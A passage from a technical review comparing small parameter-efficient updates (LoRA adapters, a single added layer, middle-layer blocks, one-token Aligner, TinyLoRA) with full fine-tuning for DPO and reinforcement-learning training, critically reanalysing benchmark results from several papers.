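| Training | $\beta=0.01$, rate $5\times10^{-7}$ | $\beta=0.01$, rate $5\times10^{-6}$ | $\beta=0.005$, rate $5\times10^{-7}$ | $\beta=0.005$, rate $5\times10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 25.20% | 12.05% | 26.94% | 6.09% |
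| LoRA, rank 128 | 6.29% | 21.50% | 7.12% | 24.97% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 4.33% | 22.04% | 5.31% | 17.99% |
| One added layer | 17.53% | 20.66% | 25.74% | 19.94% |

Full training did best at the lower rate and LoRA at the higher one. The tenfold ratio matches what Thinking Machines Lab found outside preference training, although the rates tested are too far apart to measure the ratio precisely. If both methods had used the same rate, the choice of rate would have determined which scored higher. At the best settings for full training, the rank-8 adapter scored 5.31%, slightly less than the SFT model. At the higher rate with the same $\beta$, full training scored 6.09%, and its MT-Bench score fell to 4.56. Raising the rate further did not help LoRA. At $2\times10^{-5}$, it scored 16.68% with $\beta=0.01$ and 0.42% with $\beta=0.005$.

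The best full run scored 26.94% on AlpacaEval and 46.7% on Arena-Hard. The table shows how much of its gain over SFT each smaller update kept.

| Training | Gain kept, AlpacaEval | Gain kept, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| One added layer | 94% | 96% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 91% | 89% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 77% | 86% |

The rank-8 adapter probably fell short on AlpacaEval, where it was 4.9 points behind (90% interval roughly 1.4 to 8.4). For rank 128 and the added layer, the intervals include zero but extend past 3 points, so they establish neither a gap nor a match. None of these intervals include variation between training runs. Tuning could also account for gaps of this size, since at the higher learning rate, halving $\beta$ raised the rank-128 score by 3.5 points and lowered the rank-8 score by 4.1.

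### Tasks with right answers

Full training had a clearer advantage in a study of a much smaller model. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019, 124 million parameters) to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. For DPO, they treated the correct label as the preferred response and the wrong label as the rejected one.

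| Training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 89.87% | 90.05% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 87.70% | 88.48% |

With about 40,000 test questions, the final gap of 1.6 points is far too large to be sampling error. But LoRA was already 2.2 points behind after SFT, and DPO narrowed the gap because it helped LoRA more than it helped full training. The result is therefore evidence that LoRA fell short in supervised training on this task, but it is little evidence about whether preference training needs a large update.

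Tuning may have contributed as well. Feng and Yang searched for DPO's learning rate using only the fully tuned model, then used the result, $5\times10^{-6}$, for their later DPO runs, including LoRA's. In a separate three-epoch test of SFT, their rank-16 adapter scored lower than their rank-4 one (85.2% against 85.7%), which suggests undertraining, as they note. LoRA's SFT learning rate was only four times that of full training, and they report no search for it.

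Their result differs from that of O'Neill and colleagues, whose larger, separately tuned adapters kept nearly all of the gain from supervised training. Model size may also matter, but the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate its effect.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) found no such gap on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Full DPO raised accuracy from 10.7% to 14.4%, and a rank-16 LoRA adapter raised it to 16.0%. Li concludes that using LoRA instead of full training had no detectable effect at this size. However, the full DPO result averages two runs with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and LoRA seems to have had only one run. With so few runs, the experiment could easily miss a difference of several points in either direction.

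The score is also a poor measure of ability. The untrained model got 62.9% of the problems right when the grader accepted answers in any format, but only 10.7% when it required an exact format, so the comparison mostly measures how well each method taught the model to format its answers. Li also found that the training software had been ignoring the random seed, which made supposedly separate runs identical. Li fixed this and repeated several of the runs.

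### What adapter-only experiments can show

*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) covers more than 300 experiments on four 7-billion-parameter models, with five seeds for each. The experiments show how much the starting model and the data matter when adapter size is fixed. All of them used LoRA or QLoRA, so they don't test whether full training would have done better.

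The clearest example is the open model Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version, both trained with DPO on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. A classifier then measured toxicity, giving higher scores to less toxic text.

| DPO training data | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| Harmlessness pairs | −3.70 | 3.52 |
| Helpfulness pairs | −9.38 | 2.17 |
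| Both | −9.42 | −0.03 |

The two models started with almost the same score, but DPO on the harmlessness data made the base model much worse and the instruction-tuned model better. The researchers suggest that a model without instruction tuning represents the reward too poorly for DPO to work. Supervised training on the same data improved both models (to 1.86 and 1.98), so the base model could benefit from the data. An experimenter who tried DPO only on the base model could easily have blamed the adapter for the poor result.

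The choice of data also had a large effect. BeaverTails contains more informative safe responses than HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset in which many of the "harmless" responses are refusals. Training on BeaverTails generally gave better results, and mixing the two kinds of preference was usually worse than training on one. The researchers contrast some of their findings with earlier ones from full fine-tuning, but those studies also used different models, data and algorithms, so adapters may not be the reason for the differences.

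These experiments support doing SFT first and checking the data before increasing the LoRA rank. Changing the starting model or the data can matter more than the few-point gaps between LoRA and full training.

### Training one added layer

The one-layer method in the first table comes from an earlier paper by Zhu and colleagues, *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*. They copy the model's first layer, insert the copy before the original layers, and train only the copy. The new layer must initially leave the model's output unchanged, or DPO would start from a damaged model.

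They achieve this with the layer's own structure. A transformer layer adds two corrections to its input $h$:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{norm}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h' + \mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{norm}(h')).$$

Here $\mathrm{Attn}$ is the attention part, $\mathrm{FF}$ is the feed-forward part, and $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales its input. The attention and feed-forward parts each end with multiplication by an output matrix. Zhu and colleagues set those two matrices to zero and keep the copied values everywhere else. Both corrections are then zero, so the layer passes its input on unchanged ($h_{\text{out}} = h$).

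As with LoRA, only the matrices that start at zero change at the first step. The copied values help in later steps. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with random values on Qwen2.5-7B, the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate fell from 25.74% to 20.00%, and the Arena-Hard score fell from 45.1% to 36.1%.

The paper compares the added layer with full DPO on four models. Each cell gives the scores for SFT, full DPO and one added layer, in that order.

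| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.55 / 8.38 / 9.13 | 2.8 / 15.6 / 14.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.83 / 11.44 / 11.53 | 2.0 / 11.6 / 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.42 / 25.20 / 25.74 | 8.3 / 45.5 / 45.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.06 / 20.16 / 20.45 | 3.6 / 26.2 / 24.4 |

The added layer scored slightly higher than full DPO on AlpacaEval and slightly lower on Arena-Hard for every model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the 90% interval for the difference is about ±3.3 points on AlpacaEval and ±4.5 on Arena-Hard. These results rule out losing more than about a fifth of full DPO's gain on AlpacaEval, or about 28% on Arena-Hard. This is good evidence that training one layer achieves most of the gain, but it doesn't establish a match within 3 points. The one-layer model also did worse on mathematics and follow-up questions, which these scores don't reflect.

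One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 218 million parameters, 42 million in the attention part and 176 million in the feed-forward part. That is 2.7% of the model (the earlier paper rounds it to 2%) and about ten times as many as in a rank-8 adapter on every matrix. Unlike a LoRA adapter, the added layer can't be merged into the existing weights, so the model stays one layer deeper.

The added layer took less than half as long to train as LoRA and less than a quarter as long as full DPO. Little of this difference comes from doing less arithmetic, because the new layer is at the bottom of the model and its gradients have to pass back through all the frozen layers, as LoRA's do. Most of the time saved probably comes from updating fewer parameters and from lower software overhead, since LoRA adds two small multiplications for each of 196 matrices in this model.

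Adding more layers didn't help. At the same settings, Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.66% on AlpacaEval with one added layer, 14.27% with two and 14.78% with three. The same happened with Llama-3.2-3B. One layer isn't necessarily ideal, though, because Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ in all these runs, and a larger update may need a lower rate, as full training did on Qwen2.5-7B.

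The choice of $\beta$ mattered more than the number of added layers. Llama-3.1-8B with one added layer scored 7.08% at the common value of 0.1 and 17.66% at 0.01. A larger $\beta$ imposes a stronger penalty, which limits how much any update can gain.

### Comparing the methods at a higher strength

The frozen layers also let a user adjust the strength of the preference training afterward. The model processes each prompt both with and without the added layer and combines the two sets of logits, the raw scores that determine the probability of each next token:

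$$z = \lambda\, z_{\text{trained}} + (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{ref}}.$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the SFT model, and $\lambda=1$ gives the trained model. A value above 1 exaggerates the difference between them. It approximates what training with a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$ would produce if training reached the exact optimum. The same formula works for full DPO but requires running two complete models.

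This allows a harder test of whether the two methods learned equally useful changes. On the two larger models, the methods' scores were close at $\lambda=1$ but further apart at $\lambda=2$.

| Model and benchmark | Full, $\lambda=1$ | One layer, $\lambda=1$ | Full, $\lambda=2$ | One layer, $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval | 20.16% | 20.45% | 28.63% | 20.90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arena-Hard | 26.2% | 24.4% | 36.3% | 34.3% |
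| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 25.20% | 25.74% | 36.53% | 30.99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | 45.5% | 45.1% | 58.0% | 50.3% |

Zhu and colleagues trained the added layer with half the $\beta$ on both models, so it may already have moved the model further at $\lambda=1$, and doubling the change could have taken it past its best point. But on Llama-3.1-8B, even its best AlpacaEval score at any strength they tested, 21.99% at $\lambda=1.5$, was 6.6 points below the full model's score at $\lambda=2$, with a 90% interval of roughly 3 to 10 points. Models that tie at $\lambda=1$ can therefore differ in how much they can still gain.

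The smaller models showed the opposite pattern on AlpacaEval, with the fully tuned versions scoring well below the one-layer versions at $\lambda=2$. These results are less reliable because the paper lists identical scores for the two fully tuned models, 4.50% length-controlled and 4.97% raw, so at least one pair may be a copying error.

The results on Qwen2.5-7B also suggest that none of these DPO runs had reached the exact optimum. Under the formula, doubling $\lambda$ should have the same effect as halving $\beta$. But training the full model with half the $\beta$ raised its AlpacaEval score only from 25.20% to 26.94%, while doubling $\lambda$ raised it to 36.53%. The scores of a full run and a small update after one pass through the data therefore depend partly on how close each has come to the optimum.

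### Bottom layers and top layers

Zhu and colleagues put the new layer at the bottom because of an earlier test on the model's existing layers. In that test, they trained only one or three layers, either the first or the last, and froze the rest. The table shows these results alongside those for the added layer at the same settings.

| Layers trained | Llama-3.2-3B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3.2-3B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3.1-8B, Arena-Hard |
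|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | 3.52% | 4.0% | 4.03% | 8.2% |
| Last three | 1.85% | 4.7% | 4.05% | 10.4% |
| First one | 9.49% | 9.8% | 14.94% | 24.8% |
| First three | 9.24% | 11.7% | 16.38% | 25.3% |
| One added at the bottom | 10.53% | 10.4% | 17.66% | 25.4% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, training the first layer raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 11.9 points over SFT, while training the last layer raised it by 1.0. The two layers have the same number of parameters, so the trainable fraction can't explain the difference. A paper that reports only "2.7% of the parameters" leaves out which layer was trained, and that can matter more than the percentage.

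A layer's position limits what it can do. A change in the first layer reaches every later layer, and those layers can build on it in many ways. A change in the last layer can still make some words more likely, but the model only converts that layer's output into probabilities for the next token.

The gap may be partly due to tuning, though. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ and a $\beta$ of 0.01 for every row of this table. With full training on Qwen2.5-7B, those settings gave less than half the AlpacaEval score that the lower rate gave. Training the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B also lowered its MT-Bench score to 5.67, below the SFT model's score on either turn (6.99 and 6.43). This suggests that training did some damage, which a lower rate might have prevented. The test also left out the middle layers, so it shows that training the bottom worked better than training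 the top at these settings, but not that the bottom was the best place to train.

### Blocks of middle layers

*Hierarchical Alignment* fills this gap by placing a block of LoRA adapters at different depths in the model. The block covered nine layers of Qwen2.5-7B or eleven of Llama-3.1-8B, with rank-16 adapters on the attention matrices. The researchers trained each block on 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, with three seeds, and measured the DPO loss on held-out pairs. Before DPO training, the loss is 0.6931.

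| Model | Bottom block | Best block | Top block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6919 | 0.6753 (layers 13–21 of 0–27) | 0.6854 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6699 | 0.6559 (layers 6–16 of 0–31) | 0.6817 |

Training the middle layers gave the lowest loss on both models. On Llama, training the bottom block worked better than training the top one, as in Zhu and colleagues' test. On Qwen, training the bottom block gave the worst result, barely better than no training.

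A fixed middle block fitted the preference pairs better than an adapter with exactly the same small number of parameters spread over every layer at a lower rank. The middle block's loss was lower by 0.0086 on Qwen and 0.0057 on Llama, and the 95% intervals exclude zero.

These losses come from very light training. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average margin after training the middle block was 0.039. With $\beta=0.1$, the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one had typically risen by a factor of $e^{0.39}$, or about 1.5. The order of the blocks might change after longer training or at a higher learning rate.

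A lower DPO loss also didn't reliably lead to better responses. On Llama, the adapter spread over all layers beat the middle block with the same number of parameters, although the middle block had the lower loss. The adapter's share of prompts won minus its share lost was 7.6 points with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the judge and 8.3 with GPT-5.5. On Qwen, the middle block led by 8.1 points with DeepSeek-v4-pro, and its smaller lead with GPT-5.5 was within the margin of error.

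The usual practice is to put a rank-16 adapter on every layer, which takes about three times as many parameters as adapting a single block of layers. The researchers compared the all-layer adapter with one selected block per model, layers 10–18 on Qwen and 9–19 on Llama. All three researchers rated responses to 120 prompts per model without knowing which version had written them. Counting ties as half a win, the block won 45.6% of comparisons on Qwen and 46.5% on Llama. The 95% intervals are about 40% to 51% on Qwen and 40% to 53% on Llama, so the ratings are consistent with equal quality but also with a fairly clear preference for adapting every layer. On Llama, both judge models preferred the all-layer adapter, by 6.1 and 7.7 points. That adapter had also moved the model about twice as far from the reference in KL divergence, so part of its lead may come from having trained further rather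 than from having adapters in more places.

The best evidence for a partial adapter comes from Qwen2.5-14B. A third judge, Qwen3-Max, graded responses from 1 to 5. An adapter on the middle third of the layers and one on all layers both improved on the untrained model by 0.43. The difference between them was 0.001, with a 95% interval of about ±0.05, so by this judge's grades the middle-third adapter kept at least about 88% of the all-layer adapter's gain. None of these experiments included full fine-tuning, so they can show only that one adapter does as well as another.

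The middle block also saved memory. On Qwen2.5-7B, peak training memory was 59.7 gibibytes with the middle block, 77.3 with the equally large adapter spread over all layers, and 77.4 with the all-layer adapter three times the size. Memory use therefore depended far more on the adapters' position than on their size. The likely reason is that gradients only have to reach the lowest trained layer, so the software can discard the intermediate results below it. Training the bottom layers loses this saving. Each training step also took about 19% less time with the middle block than with the spread-out adapter.

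It may not be necessary to learn or carefully choose which layers to train. *Hierarchical Alignment* cites LISA, a method that freezes most layers at random during training, as matching or exceeding full fine-tuning under the same memory budget. *Hierarchical Alignment* didn't test random sets of layers in its own DPO experiments, so its results don't show whether training a middle block works better than training a random set.

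### Where a change begins and where it shows up

Another way to look for the important layers is to compare a trained model with the original, layer by layer. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, did this with Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, using 80 preference pairs from Anthropic. Chaudhury ran both models on the same text and replaced one layer's hidden states (the numbers it passes to the next layer) in the original model with those of the tuned model, a method called activation patching. Chaudhury then measured how much each swap increased the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The increase was largest in the middle of the model's 16 layers.

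Chaudhury also fitted a regression that predicts this increase from how much the two models differ at each layer, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, and only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient. This is weak evidence that a single layer is important, because differences at neighboring layers tend to rise and fall together, and with 80 examples this type of regression may keep one of them almost arbitrarily. The coefficient was also negative (−0.18), so a larger difference at layer 8 went with a smaller increase.

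The study provides less evidence about preference training than its title suggests. Chaudhury describes the second model in the text as supervised fine-tuned, but a figure caption refers to DPO. The comparison reflects every difference between the two releases, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, and one pair of small models is too little evidence to tell how general the pattern is.

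Even a perfect patching experiment would not show which weights to train. Suppose that training changes the hidden state entering layer $\ell$ by $\delta_\ell$. For small changes,

$$\delta_{\ell+1} \approx (I+J_\ell)\,\delta_\ell + \Delta F_\ell .$$

$J_\ell$ describes how the layer's correction responds to a change in its input, $I$ carries forward the change from earlier layers, and $\Delta F_\ell$ is the change from the layer's own retrained weights. Patching measures the effect of the accumulated change, $\delta_{\ell+1}$, whereas choosing which layers to train determines where $\Delta F_\ell$ can be nonzero.

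In Zhu and colleagues' one-layer model, all the original layers are frozen, so $\Delta F_\ell$ is zero for each of them. But the added layer changes the input to the first original layer, and the change carries through to the last. Patching the middle layers could therefore show a large effect there, even though none of their weights changed.

*Hierarchical Alignment* comes closer to testing the trained weights themselves. It takes an adapter trained on all layers and keeps only one third of it at a time. The middle third alone preserved 77% of the reduction in DPO loss on Qwen and 65% on Llama. The bottom third preserved 16% and 50%, and the top third 29% and 13%. These percentages don't predict what each third would achieve if trained alone, because training adjusted each third to work with the other two.

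On Llama, the middle layers mattered most for the loss, but the bottom layers mattered most for the quality of the judged responses, which fits Zhu and colleagues' good results from training the bottom of the same model. Removing the bottom third of the adapter lowered Qwen3-Max's rating by 0.45 points out of 5, while removing the middle third had no detectable effect. A developer who can train only some of the layers can choose most safely by training a few candidate blocks, each with its own learning rate, and comparing their responses.

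## Updates of a few thousand parameters or fewer

Even at rank 1, the lowest possible, a LoRA adapter on the query and value projections of LLaMA-7B has about 524,000 parameters, because its matrices must match the width of the layers. Researchers who want to train fewer have to share parameters between layers or fix most of the adapter before training. Some report that a few thousand parameters, or even 13, are enough. But the results for the smallest updates come mainly from mathematics problems, where a program checks the answers and human preferences aren't used.

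### One trained token for all layers

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2023) claimed in *Aligner* that about 5,000 parameters are enough for preference training. Their adapter, also called Aligner, is a single trained token that all layers share. The token is a vector of 4,096 numbers, the same length as the vectors that represent words inside LLaMA2-7B.

In ordinary attention, each position in the text compares its query with the keys of the positions up to and including itself and takes a weighted average of their values. Aligner adds three steps:

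1. In each layer, the frozen key and value matrices turn the shared token $P$ into a key and a value.
2. Each position in the text attends to the shared token, separately from its attention to the text.
3. A trained number called a gate scales the result, and the layer adds it to the ordinary attention output.

The gates start at zero, so the model begins training unchanged. When there is only one token, its attention weight is always 1, because the weights have to sum to 1. The output at position $i$ of layer $\ell$ is then

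$$A_i^{\ell}=\hat A_i^{\ell}+\beta^{\ell}\,W_V^{\ell}P,$$

where $\hat A_i^{\ell}$ is the ordinary attention output, $\beta^{\ell}$ the gate and $W_V^{\ell}$ the frozen value matrix. The added term doesn't depend on the position or the prompt. One-token Aligner therefore adds a fixed vector in each layer, whatever the text is about. With ten tokens, each position can weight the tokens differently, so the added vector can depend on the text.

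Zhou and colleagues give the size of the one-token version as 5,060 parameters. A single gate per layer, as the formula suggests, would bring the total to only 4,126. The published figure fits one gate for each of the 32 attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) in the 30 layers that use the token:

$$4{,}096 + 30 \times 32 = 5{,}056.$$

The LoRA baseline has 4.19 million parameters, about 830 times as many. The same calculation gives 41,920 parameters for ten tokens, which agrees with the 42,000 in the paper's text. The paper's table gives 4.19K instead, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

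### How one token compared with LoRA

In the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained LLaMA2 models to follow instructions, using supervised examples from the Alpaca dataset. GPT-4 then compared Aligner's responses to 80 questions with those of LoRA and LLaMA-Adapter, an earlier method that trains separate tokens for each layer and has 1.23 million parameters. Each cell gives Aligner's wins, losses and ties, followed by its adjusted win rate.

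| Model and opponent | Aligner, one token | Aligner, ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, LoRA | 20 / 26 / 34 (46.3%) | 26 / 25 / 29 (50.6%) |
| 13B, LoRA | 16 / 31 / 33 (40.6%) | 21 / 28 / 31 (45.6%) |
| 7B, LLaMA-Adapter | 26 / 35 / 19 (44.4%) | 28 / 26 / 26 (51.3%) |
| 13B, LLaMA-Adapter | 22 / 28 / 30 (46.3%) | 27 / 27 / 26 (50.0%) |

(The paper prints 52.8% for ten tokens against LLaMA-Adapter at 7B, but the counts give 51.3%.)

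Zhou and colleagues describe the one-token version as comparable to LoRA. At 7B, the 95% interval for its win rate is 38% to 55%, so the result is inconclusive. At 13B, the interval is 32% to 49%, so the one-token version did worse. Its win rate was below 50% in all four comparisons. When GPT-4 separately graded the responses out of 10, the one-token version scored lowest of the four methods at both sizes. It scored 5.36 against LoRA's 5.63 at 7B, and 5.63 against LoRA's 6.16 at 13B.

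Ten tokens did better, scoring 50.6% against LoRA at 7B, which is nearly an even split. But with 80 questions, the 90% interval is 43% to 58%, so an equivalence test would pass only with a margin of about 8 points.

Learning-rate tuning might explain some of the difference at 13B. Zhou and colleagues took the learning rates for all three methods from earlier work instead of searching for the best ones, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the gap. The comparison leaves out the untrained model and full fine-tuning, so it can't show how much of full training's gain one token achieved.

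The second experiment is more relevant to preference training. Zhou and colleagues used DPO on 160,000 samples from PKU-Beaver, a dataset with safety labels, and kept only pairs in which the preferred response was safe. With GPT-4 as the judge, they found that one token performed on par with LoRA and better than LLaMA-Adapter, with some variation between categories of harm. They present these results only as a chart, so readers can't check the claim against counts of wins and losses. It is also easy for different methods to score similarly on safety, as in Sidahmed and colleagues' study, where harmlessness scores were uniformly high.

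### The argument that alignment changes form and not knowledge

Zhou and colleagues think Aligner works because following instructions and respecting values are matters of form. They define a form task as one that a prompt could in principle achieve, such as changing tone or format. They provisionally count preference alignment as a form task because a prompt can make a model answer like people with various moral values.

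They add that form guides the whole process of using knowledge, so a single component that reaches every layer should be an efficient way to learn form. In the formula, one token adds the same vector whatever the question is, so the vector can't supply different facts for different questions. This is a better reason to think one token can't hold knowledge than the one they give, which is that it is too small. Its 5,056 numbers, at two bytes each, take up about 10 kilobytes, as much as a few pages of text.

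The argument then holds only if one token does as well as LoRA on form tasks, and the evidence for this is weak. Their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores 25%, also count against it. The untrained 7B model scored 25.6%. Instruction training raised this to 28.7% with one token and 35.3% with LoRA. Alpaca teaches few of the facts in the test, so much of LoRA's gain probably came from learning how to answer such questions. This counts as form by their definition, but one token achieved only about a third of LoRA's gain.

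By contrast, after supervised training on 395,000 mathematics examples, Aligner did worse than LLaMA-Adapter until it had 300 tokens, which made the two adapters the same size. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a shared component helps with form but gives no advantage in reasoning, and that a language model therefore handles the two separately. They propose using Aligner as a probe and treating a task as mostly about form if Aligner can learn it with one token.

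The experiment measures how large an update the model needs to produce the desired behavior. Even if all the measurements are right, they don't show that the model keeps form and knowledge apart. A small update might be enough because the model already has the behavior, which could be a style or a way of reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the token trained on Alpaca with the one trained on mathematics and found that 2,408 of their 4,096 numbers were identical. They take this as a sign that a model can adapt to different tasks with very little change. Most likely, both tokens started from the same values and many of those values never changed. If so, much of the adaptation may have come from the 960 gates.

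### Prompting as the zero-parameter baseline

The idea that alignment mostly changes the form of a model's answers is older than Aligner. It comes from the 2023 LIMA study and is usually called the superficial alignment hypothesis. An expert's answer reproduced in *OpenScholar* (2024), a paper on searching scientific literature, summarizes it as the claim that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. The LIMA researchers trained LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. In a controlled study, people judged its responses to be as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. LIMA is evidence about how little data alignment needs, rather than how few parameters must be trained.

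URIAL, another 2023 method, trains no parameters. It puts a few example exchanges in a suitable style before the user's question. It is a natural baseline for very small updates, since an adapter that does no better than a good prompt offers little improvement in quality.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested LIMA and URIAL alongside Llama 2's official chat models. They also measured how much of the chat models' behavior they could reproduce by changing only the output layer, the final matrix that converts the last hidden state into a score for each possible next token. They froze the rest of the base model and trained a correction to this matrix to bring the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the chat model's. The correction can change which words the model is likely to produce but not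 how the earlier layers process the text.

Each cell in the table gives the score for the 7B model, then for the 13B model. Lower is better for toxicity and harm.

| Model | Grade-school mathematics | Toxicity | Harm score | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% / 6.6% | 0.77 / 0.85 | 3.84 / 4.34 | 34% / 23% |
| Base with URIAL prompt | 4.9% / 17.7% | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.29 / 1.23 | 41% / 50% |
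| Base trained on LIMA | 5.8% / 11.4% | 0.86 / 0.91 | 4.63 / 4.61 | 42% / 51% |
| Base with new output layer | 14.0% / 22.6% | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 66% / 55% |
| Official chat model | 23.0% / 32.4% | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 68% / 71% |

Prompting alone removed the measured toxicity and about 90% of the excess harm score. A tiny adapter that matches LoRA on safety may therefore have done little more than a prompt could. Zhou and colleagues' DPO experiment does not rule this out, because they compared Aligner only with other trained adapters.

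Prompting helped less with the other two scores. On the 13B model, URIAL recovered 43% of the chat model's gain in mathematics and 56% of its gain in truthful answers. On the 7B model, it recovered only 6% and 21%. The 13B result is also a problem for Zhou and colleagues' definition of form, because if a form task is one that prompting can achieve, part of the gain in mathematics counts as form too.

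The new output layer recovered all of the safety gains but only 53% to 62% of the gain in mathematics. In one example, the model with the new layer copied the chat model's step-by-step layout and got each subtotal right, but added \$204, \$160 and \$330 to get \$894 instead of \$694. The correction removed more of the difference between the base and chat models in roughly the first ten tokens of a response, where they differed most, than it did later. Chen, Perin and colleagues conclude that alignment isn't merely superficial.

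That conclusion applies to all the differences between a base model and a chat model, including those from supervised training. The missing mathematics may have come from the supervised examples, in which case preference training itself could still change mostly style.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) raises a similar objection based on supervised training with varying amounts of data. The models had learned most of the style and format after about 100 examples, but their reasoning kept improving as the data grew. The researchers warn that someone skimming the 100-example model's responses could wrongly conclude that it had learned the task, because its incorrect answers looked right. A judge model that gives much weight to presentation could make the same mistake when comparing a tiny update with a full one.

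One-token Aligner could be useful even if it only performed as well as a prompt. The model has to process the prompt's examples with every request, and they take up space in its context, while Aligner adds only a vector per layer.

### Thirteen parameters for mathematics

Much smaller updates than Aligner's can work when the training method is different. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which can shrink an adapter to a single number. It starts from the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix $W$ into directions ordered by strength. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, keeps the $r$ strongest directions and trains only a small matrix $R$ that recombines them:

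$$W' = W + U\Sigma R V^{\top}.$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the decomposition and stay frozen. Morris and colleagues set $r=2$, so $R$ has four entries. They then replaced $R$ with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i.$$

Training changes only the $u$ weights $v_i$, which several matrices can share. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 matrices, seven in each of its 28 layers. Training one weight per matrix takes 196 parameters, and letting up to 16 matrices share a weight reduces that to 13. These 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, but merging them into the model changes nearly every entry of all 196 matrices.

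Morris and colleagues trained these adapters with GRPO on mathematics problems, rewarding each correct answer. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and how much of full fine-tuning's gain each adapter achieved.

| Model | Parameters trained | Average score | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | none | 32.7 | |
| | 16 | 37.1 | 29% |
| | 252 | 45.0 | 80% |
| | 504 | 46.1 | 88% |
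| | all | 48.0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 40.3 | |
| | 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| | 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| | 392 | 54.4 | 95% |
| | all | 55.2 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | none | 37.2 | |
| | 196 | 43.7 | 29% |
| | 392 | 52.8 | 70% |
| | all | 59.5 | 100% |

The larger instruction-tuned model kept more of the gain with fewer parameters. Morris and colleagues found the same trend across the Qwen2.5 family and suggest that training a handful of parameters might be enough for many tasks in trillion-parameter models. Other factors matter too. With 196 trained parameters, the mathematics version of the 7B model kept only a third as much of its gain as the instruction-tuned version did. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same score, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have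 included similar problems.

The comparison may favor the adapters, because Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each adapter size but took the scores for the untrained and fully tuned models from another study. The averages are also noisy, because one of the six benchmarks has only 30 problems.

In the best-known result, training 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on grade-school math problems from 76% to 91%. In the setup used for the table, the same model scored 88.2% on those problems before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore reflect the prompt and answer format, as in Li's DPO experiment.

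Supervised training did much worse than reinforcement learning with so few parameters. Both started at 76%. Supervised training reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 91% and 95%. Supervised training worked best with updates of at least a million parameters. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the amount of detail in example solutions, which the adapter has to learn whether or not it helps with the task.

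An independent study suggests that the checked answer matters, not the reinforcement learning algorithm. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models from four families and compared GRPO with Bayesian optimization, which uses no gradients. Bayesian optimization tries a set of values for the adapter, counts how many problems the language model solves, and uses a statistical model of all the results so far to choose the next values. With up to four trained parameters, it matched or exceeded GRPO's gains while using about 30% of the training computation. On grade-school problems, for example, Qwen2.5-7B with two trained parameters scored 4.9 points higher after Bayesian optimization than after GRPO. The average lead across four base models was 1.4 points.

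Morris and colleagues' TinyLoRA results also weaken Zhou and colleagues' contrast between form and reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that mathematics needed a large adapter, but they used supervised training. With rewards for correct answers, training just 13 parameters produced much of the gain. The size of the smallest sufficient update therefore depends on the training method as well as the task, so it is a poor test of whether a task is about form or reasoning. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the knowledge to solve these problems and only has to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions.

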